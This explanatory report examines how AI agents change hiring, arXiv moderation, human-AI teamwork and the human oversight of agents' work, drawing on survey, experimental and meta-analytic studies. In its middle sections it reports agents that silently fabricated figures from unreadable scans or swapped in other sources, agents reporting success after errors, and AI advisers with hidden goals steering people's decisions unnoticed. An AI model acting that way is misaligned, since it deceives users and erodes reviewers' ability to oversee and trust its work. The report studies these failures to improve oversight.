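In an April 2026 survey, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams said AI had led them to cut back on hiring, as did about one in five managers of software engineers. One employee said the improvement for engineers who make software run faster "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". Interviewers wrote more about independence and judgement in their notes on candidates, and gave less weight to knowledge of a particular technical field.

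One possible explanation is that senior engineers have limited attention. Junior engineers and agents both need a senior colleague to explain tasks and check the results. If there isn't enough time for both, the company may prefer agents for well-defined tasks and look for new employees who need little supervision. The steady junior share in non-technical departments fits this explanation, since agents have taken over more of the work in programming than elsewhere. But a famous, wealthy company can also attract experienced engineers who would once have gone to its competitors, so it might have hired fewer juniors even without agents.

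Hochstein points out that senior engineers start as juniors, so an industry that stopped hiring juniors would eventually run out of seniors. In the exception model, seniors are the people who settle the hard cases. Anthropic tracks jobs at risk and moves existing staff into new roles, but Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that of these measures, "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

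### When a gatekeeper limits what comes in

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers without waiting for a journal's reviewers, has a similar problem with work from outside. Volunteer moderators decide what it accepts. Physics Today once put its average intake at roughly 24,000 submissions a month. By September 2026 it had reached 40,363, about twice as many as two years earlier, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv reported this in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), when it limited each person to two submissions a month and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI.

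In the queue model, arrivals had doubled while the reviewers were still volunteers with limited time. The Decoder reports that arXiv had already begun to rely more on outside peer review to filter review articles and position papers. That eases the load on arXiv's moderators, but the journals and conferences that do the reviewing also depend on people with limited time. The new limit is meant to reduce arrivals instead.

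Total submissions did not fall in the first month of the preprint server's limit per author. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) that October's 42,152 submissions were a record at the time. The total might have been higher without the limit, but a limit per person can't control how many people submit. If 10,000 people each submit one paper a month and another 1,000 each submit four, the total is 14,000. A limit of two per person cuts that to 12,000, but if 2,000 more people then submit one paper each, the total returns to 14,000.

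The limit also applies equally to careful and careless authors. A scientist with three sound papers has to hold one back until the next month, because telling sound papers from weak ones would take more of arXiv's moderators' time. An organisation that runs its own agents has an easier remedy, because it can stop them from starting new work whenever, say, five finished items are waiting for review.

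## Do people and AI systems working together do better than either alone?

An organisation with too little human attention needs to know where a person improves the result. Saying that people "do better with AI" doesn't settle this, because it can mean either that a person does better with AI than without it, or that the two together do better than whichever of them is better alone.

### Two comparisons

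Imagine that a council tests three ways of deciding whether to pay or dispute 100 invoices. The numbers are invented.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 80 |
| Agent alone | 90 |
| Clerk, after seeing the agent's advice | 86 |

With the agent's advice, the clerk makes six more correct decisions. But the council would have done better still by letting the agent decide alone. The clerk corrected four of the agent's ten mistakes and wrongly overruled it in eight of the 90 cases where it was right:

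team's correct decisions = agent's correct decisions + mistakes corrected − correct decisions spoiled

or 90 + 4 − 8 = 86. A person who has the last word improves on the agent only by correcting more decisions than they spoil.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call a gain in the first comparison "human augmentation" and a gain in the second "human-AI synergy". If the law requires a person to decide, the council can't use the agent alone, so only the first comparison matters. The second matters when the council could remove the clerk from the step.

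Counting correct decisions can also mislead. If one of the four mistakes was a £50,000 payment to a fraudster, and each of the eight spoiled decisions only delayed a payment by a day, the council should keep the clerk. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about diagnosing X-rays and deciding bail, where a rare error can be extremely harmful.

### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted the results into a common measure, Hedges' g:

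g = (team's average score − comparison group's average score) / standard deviation

People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size (g) of 0.64. This means their average score was about 0.64 standard deviations higher, where the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

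The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (−0.54). One of the studies used the same interface and equally accurate AI for two different tasks:

| Correct answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
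| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. People who could barely spot a fake review had little basis for overruling the AI.

The average effect of working together also varied by type of task. It was negative for decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). It was positive for creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (0.19), but there were too few results to rule out zero. Creating something often takes both an idea and a lot of routine work, so a person and an AI can divide the work between them. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance.

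These experiments predate today's agents, and most of the AI in them did not generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis*, a successor published by the same researchers in October 2026, covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
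| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The new analysis found the same pattern. But only 54 of its 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so most research on working with generative AI doesn't show whether people and AI together do better than the AI alone. Without a few outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20.

The researchers also found that teams did better in both comparisons when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. They treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

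AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage in what they call a sanity check, and an agent from another developer audited more samples. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the first analysis, argues that research should pay more attention to how people learn from working with AI. Such learning could matter a great deal in an office. Unlike someone who answers a few dozen questions without feedback, the clerk sees which disputes suppliers concede and may learn over several months where the agent goes wrong.

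### Choosing whose answer to use

The same response notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements often does produce synergy. In principle, software could take the AI's answer in some cases and a person's in others, so nobody would have to decide when to overrule the AI.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined human and AI answers to questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 68.9% correctly on its own, and the majority answer from three to five people was correct 49.9% of the time. Software that used the model's answer when the model was confident, and could use the people's answer when it was not, raised accuracy to 69.3%.

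The gain could have been larger. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given an accuracy of about 78%. But the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did not show which questions to give to people.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) found a similar gap with other models. On one set of 717 questions, Claude Sonnet alone scored 53.4%. Combining its answers with those of unaided people gave 53.2% at best, while always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 70.4%. People correctly answered some questions that the model got wrong, but the software could not identify those questions.

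### The same tasks done by people and by agents

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (October 2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues compared, step by step, how people and agents work. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Four agent systems did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent. The researchers recorded every action and used software to group them into steps.

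The freelancers and agents followed much the same steps, but the freelancers worked in programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code for almost everything, even design.

The agents took about 88% less time than the freelancers. Wang and colleagues report that agents were 88.3 to 96.6% faster, but the upper figure refers to the number of actions, and an agent can type a whole file in one action. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two versions of OpenHands cost $0.94 and $2.39, or 96.2% and 90.4% less. Those costs exclude the other two systems and any human checking.

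The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower, and some of their failures were hard to see. One agent could not read the numbers in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web and used other reports instead.

About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools. Freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed over whole tasks were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. The evidence for the slowdown is weak. It rests on about three people, if a quarter of the 48 freelancers used AI and a quarter of those handed over the whole task. Those people also chose to hand it over, and Wang and colleagues suggest that they may have known less about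 the task.

Wang and colleagues propose dividing work by step, according to how easily a program could do it:

- Agents take the steps that code can do reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet.
- People keep the steps that depend on looking closely at something, such as reading a poor scan.
- For steps in between, such as designing a logo, it is still unclear whether agents should write code or learn to use the same tools as people.

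In a demonstration of this idea, Manus had failed a data-analysis task because it got stuck finding the files. A person then found and collected them, and Manus completed the analysis. Together they took 68.7% less time than a person alone. The pair did better than either alone, which is synergy in the strict sense, but this is a single case.

Agents have improved a good deal since then. The Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures the share of real freelance projects that agents complete well enough for a paying client to accept, as judged by humans. Manus led at the test's launch with 2.5%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to Inbenta's *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs*. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's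 GPT-6 Astra 69% on a test of business workflows, but the model met every criterion in only 31% of attempts on a test of reasoning over professional documents.

Agents can therefore probably take over some of the steps that Wang and colleagues left to people. An organisation that divides work this way would need to retest the division whenever it changes models.

### An agent in place of a colleague

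In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) instead tested what happens when an agent replaces a human partner. In October 2024 they randomly paired 2,234 people in the United States with each other or with an agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad. The researchers did not tell participants what kind of partner they had, though nearly all of those with an agent guessed.

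According to the October 2026 version of the paper, people working with an agent produced 50% more ads per person than people in human pairs, so one person with an agent produced about three-quarters as many ads as a pair. Independent raters preferred the text from people working with agents and the images from human pairs. The agent-assisted texts were also more alike.

The way people worked changed as well:

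- They sent 56% more messages, and a larger share of these concerned the task.
- They exchanged a smaller share of social and emotional messages.
- They made 73% fewer direct edits to the text.
- Their partner did 58% of the text work, compared with 50% in human pairs.

After people praised the agent's work, the agent did more of the writing over the next few minutes, but no such change followed praise in human pairs. The change with agents resembles programmers' shift from doing each step themselves to directing an agent, and here it happened within a single session.

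Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where people saw them almost five million times. They found no overall difference between the two groups in clicks, cost per click or reading time. Ads with better text got slightly more clicks and longer reading times, but the effect was too small to change the overall result.

The experiment cannot show whether there was synergy or augmentation, because nobody worked alone and the agent never worked without a person. Someone working alone might also have made more ads than a human pair made per person, because they would not have needed a partner's agreement on each ad. The results do suggest that an agent can partly replace a second person in this kind of work. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current agents may not share its weakness with images.

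### A case where the team won

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found that people and AI working together did better than either did alone. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop and had to meet demand without paying to store too much. A standard formula recommended an order each round, and the AI could accept or change it. The game was scored, with a higher score meaning more profit.

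| Who decided the order | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| AI, with the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| AI, with a person's general guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person, with the AI's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |

The last arrangement scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the AI working alone. People improved on the AI's orders by reacting to sudden changes in demand, expecting blazers to sell better in autumn, and noticing when a delivery was never going to arrive. The formula kept counting lost deliveries as stock on its way, and the AI sometimes accepted that count. But people who gave only occasional guidance did not improve on the AI alone, so the person's role in the decision mattered too.

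Working with an AI can raise people's average score even if nobody does better than the higher of their own score and the AI's. Suppose the AI scores 50 alone, half the people score 40 alone and the other half score 60. If the weaker half follow the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the weaker half score 50 and the stronger half still score 60, so the average rises from 50 to 55.

Baek and colleagues could not observe the same person playing the same game both with and without AI, but they proved a minimum for the share of people who must have truly gained:

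share who gained ≥ the largest value, over all scores *t*, of *F*ₐ(*t*) − *F*ᵦ(*t*)

Here *F*ₐ(*t*) is the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the AI's is *t* or lower, and *F*ᵦ(*t*) is the share who score *t* or lower when working with the AI. If *F*ₐ is 70% at some score and *F*ᵦ is only 40%, at least 30% of people must have done better with the AI than either would have alone. In the three versions of the game, this minimum was between 30% and 60%. The others may have gained nothing or done worse, and the average individual gain was clearly above zero in only one version.

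### Getting the person's knowledge into the work

A new team member with relevant expertise is little use if nobody knows when to consult them. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 sessions in which AI simulated the people on data-analysis teams. Adding members could lower a team's results when nothing organised their work. Results improved when the team had a shared memory and certain actions needed a particular member's approval. Real people may behave differently.

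Agents also differ in how well they draw out what others know. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in small teams made up entirely of software. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts. In one kind of test, a teammate had the deciding fact but did not realise it mattered, so the model had to keep asking. The leading models passed 88% of these tests, while models that anyone can download passed 30%. When the teammate became upset and withdrew, the leading models passed only 45%.

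The council's clerk could easily be that teammate. They may know that the budget holder often agrees prices by phone but never mention it, because the agent asks only whether the invoice matches the order.

### When adding a person helps

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models mathematically when a person working with AI can do better than either alone. As AI improves, it may pass one threshold above which its advice helps the person, and another above which the organisation does better to use the AI alone, because people make poor use of its advice. Working together can be the best option only if the AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them.

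The range between the thresholds narrows as the person's knowledge overlaps more with the AI's. A clerk who reads the same invoice and order as the agent can add little except a second opinion, unless the clerk also knows about something the agent could not have worked out however capable it was, such as a telephone call.

But the clerk also has to know when to use that knowledge. In the council's test, the clerk reviewed all 100 invoices, corrected four mistakes and changed eight correct decisions to wrong ones. Suppose all four mistakes involved prices agreed by telephone, and the supplier had mentioned the call each time. If the clerk had checked only those four invoices, the council would have had 94 correct decisions instead of 86, with far less work for the clerk. If the suppliers had not mentioned the calls, the clerk would have had to search all 100 invoices to find the four mistakes.

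## Can people still catch errors once their job is to check?

The council's clerk, who corrected four of the agent's ten mistakes, may have spent years comparing invoices with orders by hand. A successor who sees only the cases that agents pass on may never get that practice. Engineers met the same problem when computers took over control of factories and power stations, and many researchers still start from a short 1983 paper on it.

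### Hard cases and little practice

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can add to the operator's problems instead of removing them. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then has to watch a system that nearly always works and take over when it fails.

Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both harder than they sound. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and an up-to-date picture of what the system has been doing. Bainbridge also noticed that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that background. As automation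 improves, the cases left to people become rarer and harder, and they get less practice at handling them.

A clerk can spend an afternoon on a disputed invoice, while a plant operator may have only minutes to deal with a problem. But the clerk may get no warning of an error, because an agent that has paid the wrong amount may report success, whereas a plant usually sounds an alarm when something goes wrong.

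In a 2004 paper that Hochstein later applied to Anthropic's agents, Klein, Woods and colleagues described what a machine would need to be a good team member. It should make its state and intentions obvious, pick up signals about what people are doing, behave predictably and accept redirection. It should also help people direct their attention, partly by judging whether something is worth interrupting them for. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the agent that invented figures for scanned bills gave no sign that it could not read the bills. A message saying so would have shown the user what to check.

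### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

An agent can also influence the person judging its work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts that measured the strength of this influence.

Each participant analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether the service raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not defined productivity. Participants worked with Claude Code for about an hour and then advised the board. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five choices they had to make, each with two defensible options.

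| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels of productivity, adjusted for differences between farms |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |
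| Recommendation | Expand the service | End it |

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

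In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind the trial, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time on the first four choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If nobody chose an option merely to defy the agent, the coin toss that set the agent's side determined 72 of every 100 choices. Half of the other 28 matched the agent's side by luck, which brings the total to 86.

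The coin flip for the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the recommendation is based on an estimate that the four earlier choices affect. The sides assigned for those choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

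The researchers mainly compared participants whose agents argued opposite sides of the same choice. KIberblick also reports that when they ran the agent with no assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, the agent might therefore have pushed most analysts in the same direction on this task.

Eleven people chose not to use AI, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 with the agent. They may have differed from the others in skill or effort, so this comparison is much weaker than the one based on coin flips. Still, analysts who avoid agents to protect their independence may make more ordinary mistakes.

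### What the analysts noticed

Nobody suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's opinions. Participants remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The other 85% may still have been aware of the agent's influence, since people who justify a choice usually give their reasons without saying who first suggested them. But a manager who read only these explanations would have seen little sign that an agent had shaped the work.

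In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one, and in 39% of them the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The trial covered one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent also had instructions to argue for one side, and an agent that set out both options might have much less influence.

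### Following a suggestion is not the same as missing an error

Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. That definition applies only when there is a right answer, and Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately chose decisions that had none. For example, if the advisory service raised yield per hectare by 5% but yield per dollar of cost by only 2%, and the threshold were 3–4%, the first measure would support expanding the service and the second would support ending it. An analyst who took the agent's suggestion would not be making a mistake in either case, so a reviewer who looked only for mistakes would approve both reports.

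The board still loses out, because it hired an analyst partly to judge which measure suits the cooperative, and the analyst may never have made that judgement. It also loses the benefit of asking several people. If three analysts are equally likely to pick either measure, they all agree 25% of the time. If the same agent favours one measure and each analyst independently chooses that measure 86% of the time, they all agree 64% of the time. The board might take their agreement as confirmation, even though it came mostly from the agent.

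In other experiments, some answers are better than others. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises one by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three inferior ones. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and some of those also used known persuasion techniques.

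The advisers with hidden goals raised the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 98% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 87% for the adviser with only a hidden goal and 79% for the one that also used persuasion techniques. These participants were making personal choices, not checking work for an employer, but the results suggest that user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether advice is sound.

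People can also trust a machine too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists. Giving them its predictions did not improve their average performance, and they often overrode its high-confidence predictions. They needed to tell good predictions from bad ones, and training them to be more suspicious of AI would not have helped.

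### Finding faults in finished work

For most office tasks, a reviewer sees the finished output and perhaps a log. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different view of the work would help. They built Trace2Flow, which turns the record of an agent's completed task into a diagram. Each box is a step, and a reviewer can click it to see what went in and what came out.

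The researchers wrote several prompts for each task, recorded what the agent did and selected runs that had gone wrong. In some runs the prompt misstated or omitted a requirement, and in others the agent failed to follow the prompt. Twenty regular users of AI agents then watched replays of these runs and judged whether each task had succeeded. Each person reviewed some tasks with an ordinary chat interface and others with the diagram added to it.

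| Task | Fault | Correct judgements, chat only | Correct judgements, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles | Prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Listing books | Prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Screening job applicants | Agent treated a fictional place as part of Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
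| Adding customer reviews | Agent added old reviews along with new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

Overall, reviewers judged correctly in 65% of sessions with the diagram and 30% without it. The diagram helped most when the fault changed the structure of the work. One participant spotted the missing sheet of books because a branch was missing from the diagram. It helped less when every step was present but one contained a bad judgement, as with the fictional town. A diagram of the financial analyst's task would probably have the same weakness, since a step labelled "open the third-quarter workbook" looks correct whichever workbook the agent opened.

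Accuracy also varied with how reviewers used the evidence. Reviewers who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who looked at the output and the diagram but didn't compare sources were right in 4 of 8. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the prompt, were right in 17 of 23. Reviewers chose their own methods, so those who compared sources may have been right more often because they were more careful people.

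Wu and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of how well people would check work in an office, where most of it is sound. Every task in the study contained a fault, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The diagram might have made some people more suspicious in general, though many who found the faults in the news and book tasks gave it as their reason.

The study asked participants to complete a similar task, not to repair the faults. They did this either by adapting the diagram or by writing a new prompt. They succeeded in 74% of sessions with the diagram and 57% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and took about as long either way.

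### What happens to people's skills

A reviewer who knows the work is more likely to notice errors in it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (October 2026) tested this by giving 20 professionals the same agent and the same data-science assessment, which a large American company uses in hiring. Participants who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they completed less of the assessment.

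In Anthropic's trial with the analysts, by contrast, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. Both studies are small, but their results are compatible. Expertise helps people spot an invalid solution, though it may be less useful for resisting a reasonable argument about a choice with no right answer.

If expertise matters this much, agents that prevent people from acquiring it are a problem. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. People who used the assistant to get explanations did better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use it, so those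 who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

This trial supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations, who never learn to do the work by hand. It does not show that experienced people lose their skills. Showing that would require testing the same people over months or years.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it. Drawing on other people's research, they claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

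One argument is that the design of current agents makes people pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that generates plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests for permission tire people out, and they start to approve without looking. They also do less of the work themselves, so their knowledge of it declines.

Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer uses approvals as a sign of success in training, a tired reviewer's quick approval counts as much as a careful one. Over time, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make reviewers even less careful.

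The evidence is strongest for the claim that design affects whether people catch errors. In Wu and colleagues' study, reviewers using an ordinary chat interface missed most of the faults, and more reviewers noticed them when the same information was presented in a better form. Experienced Claude Code users let more actions through without approving them, which could reflect fatigue or justified trust. Many survey respondents pass on AI work they cannot explain, which suggests that careful checking is often missing, though not that it has declined.

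The claim about lasting damage has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, as well as developers' own accounts of boredom and lost attention. Neither measures whether someone has become worse at catching an agent's errors.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, offers contrary evidence from a study of 669 developers before and after agents began contributing to their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers whose projects had no visible agent activity, so agents on the project were probably not the cause. After agents arrived, testing improved slightly and descriptions of proposed changes became 77% longer, although agents may have written many of those descriptions.

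Awan's result weakens the case that agents make reviewers careless but does not refute it. Developers in the comparison group may have used AI privately, so AI could have contributed to the decline in both groups. The study measured how people reviewed, not how many faults they missed.

The experiment with biased advisers supports one link in the feedback loop, because people called those advisers helpful even though their advice was worse. No one knows whether the whole loop operates in any agent now in use, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it potential.

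They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That makes adapting harder, but not impossible. The Claude Code users who approved fewer steps also interrupted more often, and some may have learned what to watch for.

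### Evidence and second opinions

Some remedies change what the reviewer sees. The clearest tested example is the diagram in Wu and colleagues' study, though the test was small. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists in 2026, gives examples of what a researcher needs to know after handing over a data analysis: which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether someone can reproduce the results. For the council, this might mean linking each number in a dispute letter to the line of the order it came from.

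An explanation written by the agent is weaker evidence, because it may not match what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing it with the raw log, and warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Even Trace2Flow uses a language model to build its diagram from the log, so the diagram could contain mistakes.

None of this would help much when the evidence supports both of two options. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could make the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Turner proposes a standing instruction for the agent to identify such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial tested none of these ideas, but its results are a reason for caution about asking people first, since most participants who had already taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. Recording their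 first answers would at least show that they had changed their minds.

### Samples and planted errors

Checking a random sample is a way to find faults that nobody flagged. If a share *f* of outputs is faulty and the checker notices a share *h* of the faults, then in a sample of *n* outputs

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − *f* × *h*)ⁿ

If 2% of outputs are faulty and a checker notices 90% of faults, the checker has a 60% chance of finding at least one fault in a sample of 50 outputs. If the checker notices only 45% of faults, the chance falls to 36%. Sampling reduces the amount of checking, but finding faults still depends on the checker's skill and attention.

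Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by inserting known errors into an agent's output. They would treat misses as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

The results also give an estimate of how many real faults the reviewer missed:

estimated real faults = real faults found × errors planted / planted errors caught

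Suppose the council plants 20 errors among a month's invoices, and the clerk catches 14 of them along with 35 real faults. If the clerk caught the same share of real faults as of planted errors, there were 35 × 20 / 14, or 50, real faults, and 15 got through. With so few planted errors, the true total could plausibly be from about 40 to 77. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones, but an altered total is easier to plant than an error involving a price agreed by telephone. The council would also need to ensure that nobody pays a planted invoice.

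Mitchell and colleagues did not test planted errors on people who oversee agents. They warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could turn it into a performance target. A clerk worried about missing a planted error might start disputing correct invoices.

### Practice and better timing

Rotating people back to hands-on work is the most direct answer to Bainbridge. The council could give the clerk one invoice in ten to process from start to finish without an agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work and moving people between tasks, to maintain skills and reduce fatigue. The coding trial suggests that doing the work by hand helps people learn it, but it did not test how much practice an experienced person needs to stay good at it. Employers would be paying for slower work now to prevent errors that might not appear for years.

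Asking for approval less often could save people's attention for the requests that matter. Mitchell and colleagues propose letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all of it for review, with separate approval for consequential actions. MIT IDE, a centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies the digital economy, reports early research on timing in which Renée Gosline found that well-placed, deliberate pauses or extra steps improved results with little loss of efficiency. Demirer and colleagues argue for checking a chain of steps only once, but their argument concerns efficiency, not how many errors people catch.

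Waiting until the end to check is also risky, because a mistake in an early step can affect every later one. The council's agent could process a batch of routine invoices and present them together for review, but it should ask about a supplier's changed bank details before it pays anything.

Like IMDA, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ties such requests to an action's risk and reversibility, but adds that organisations can relax approval as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible if they measure reliability independently, but an agent also looks reliable when its reviewers approve everything without reading it. Planted errors and audits by a second person would help distinguish a reliable agent from one whose reviewers aren't checking. If the agent is reliable, the clerk will see fewer mistakes and need more deliberate practice to recognise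 them.

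## How are employers redrawing jobs and responsibility?

Whether the clerk gets time to practise, or even to check properly, depends on how the council designs the job and whom it holds responsible for mistakes. Three studies from 2026 examine how AI is changing these arrangements. Anthropic's *Working with AI* draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. *Humans in the Loop*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers more than twenty companies in healthcare and life sciences; retail; manufacturing; and finance, insurance and real estate. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, by Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, analyses 283,484 job adverts from the UK Civil Service and uses a language model to redesign some of the jobs.

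The first two studies describe changes that companies say they have made. The third measured a fall in recruitment, but the redesigned jobs it describes have not been put into practice.

According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, Anthropic chose a variety of companies for its interviews, including start-ups built around AI, century-old firms, law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies. The interview counts are therefore a poor guide to how common each finding is in the wider economy. The companies had also all chosen to use Claude, so they may be keener on AI than most.

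### Automation from above and experiments from below

Anthropic describes three patterns: managers automate work from above, employees experiment from below, and companies reorganise around AI.

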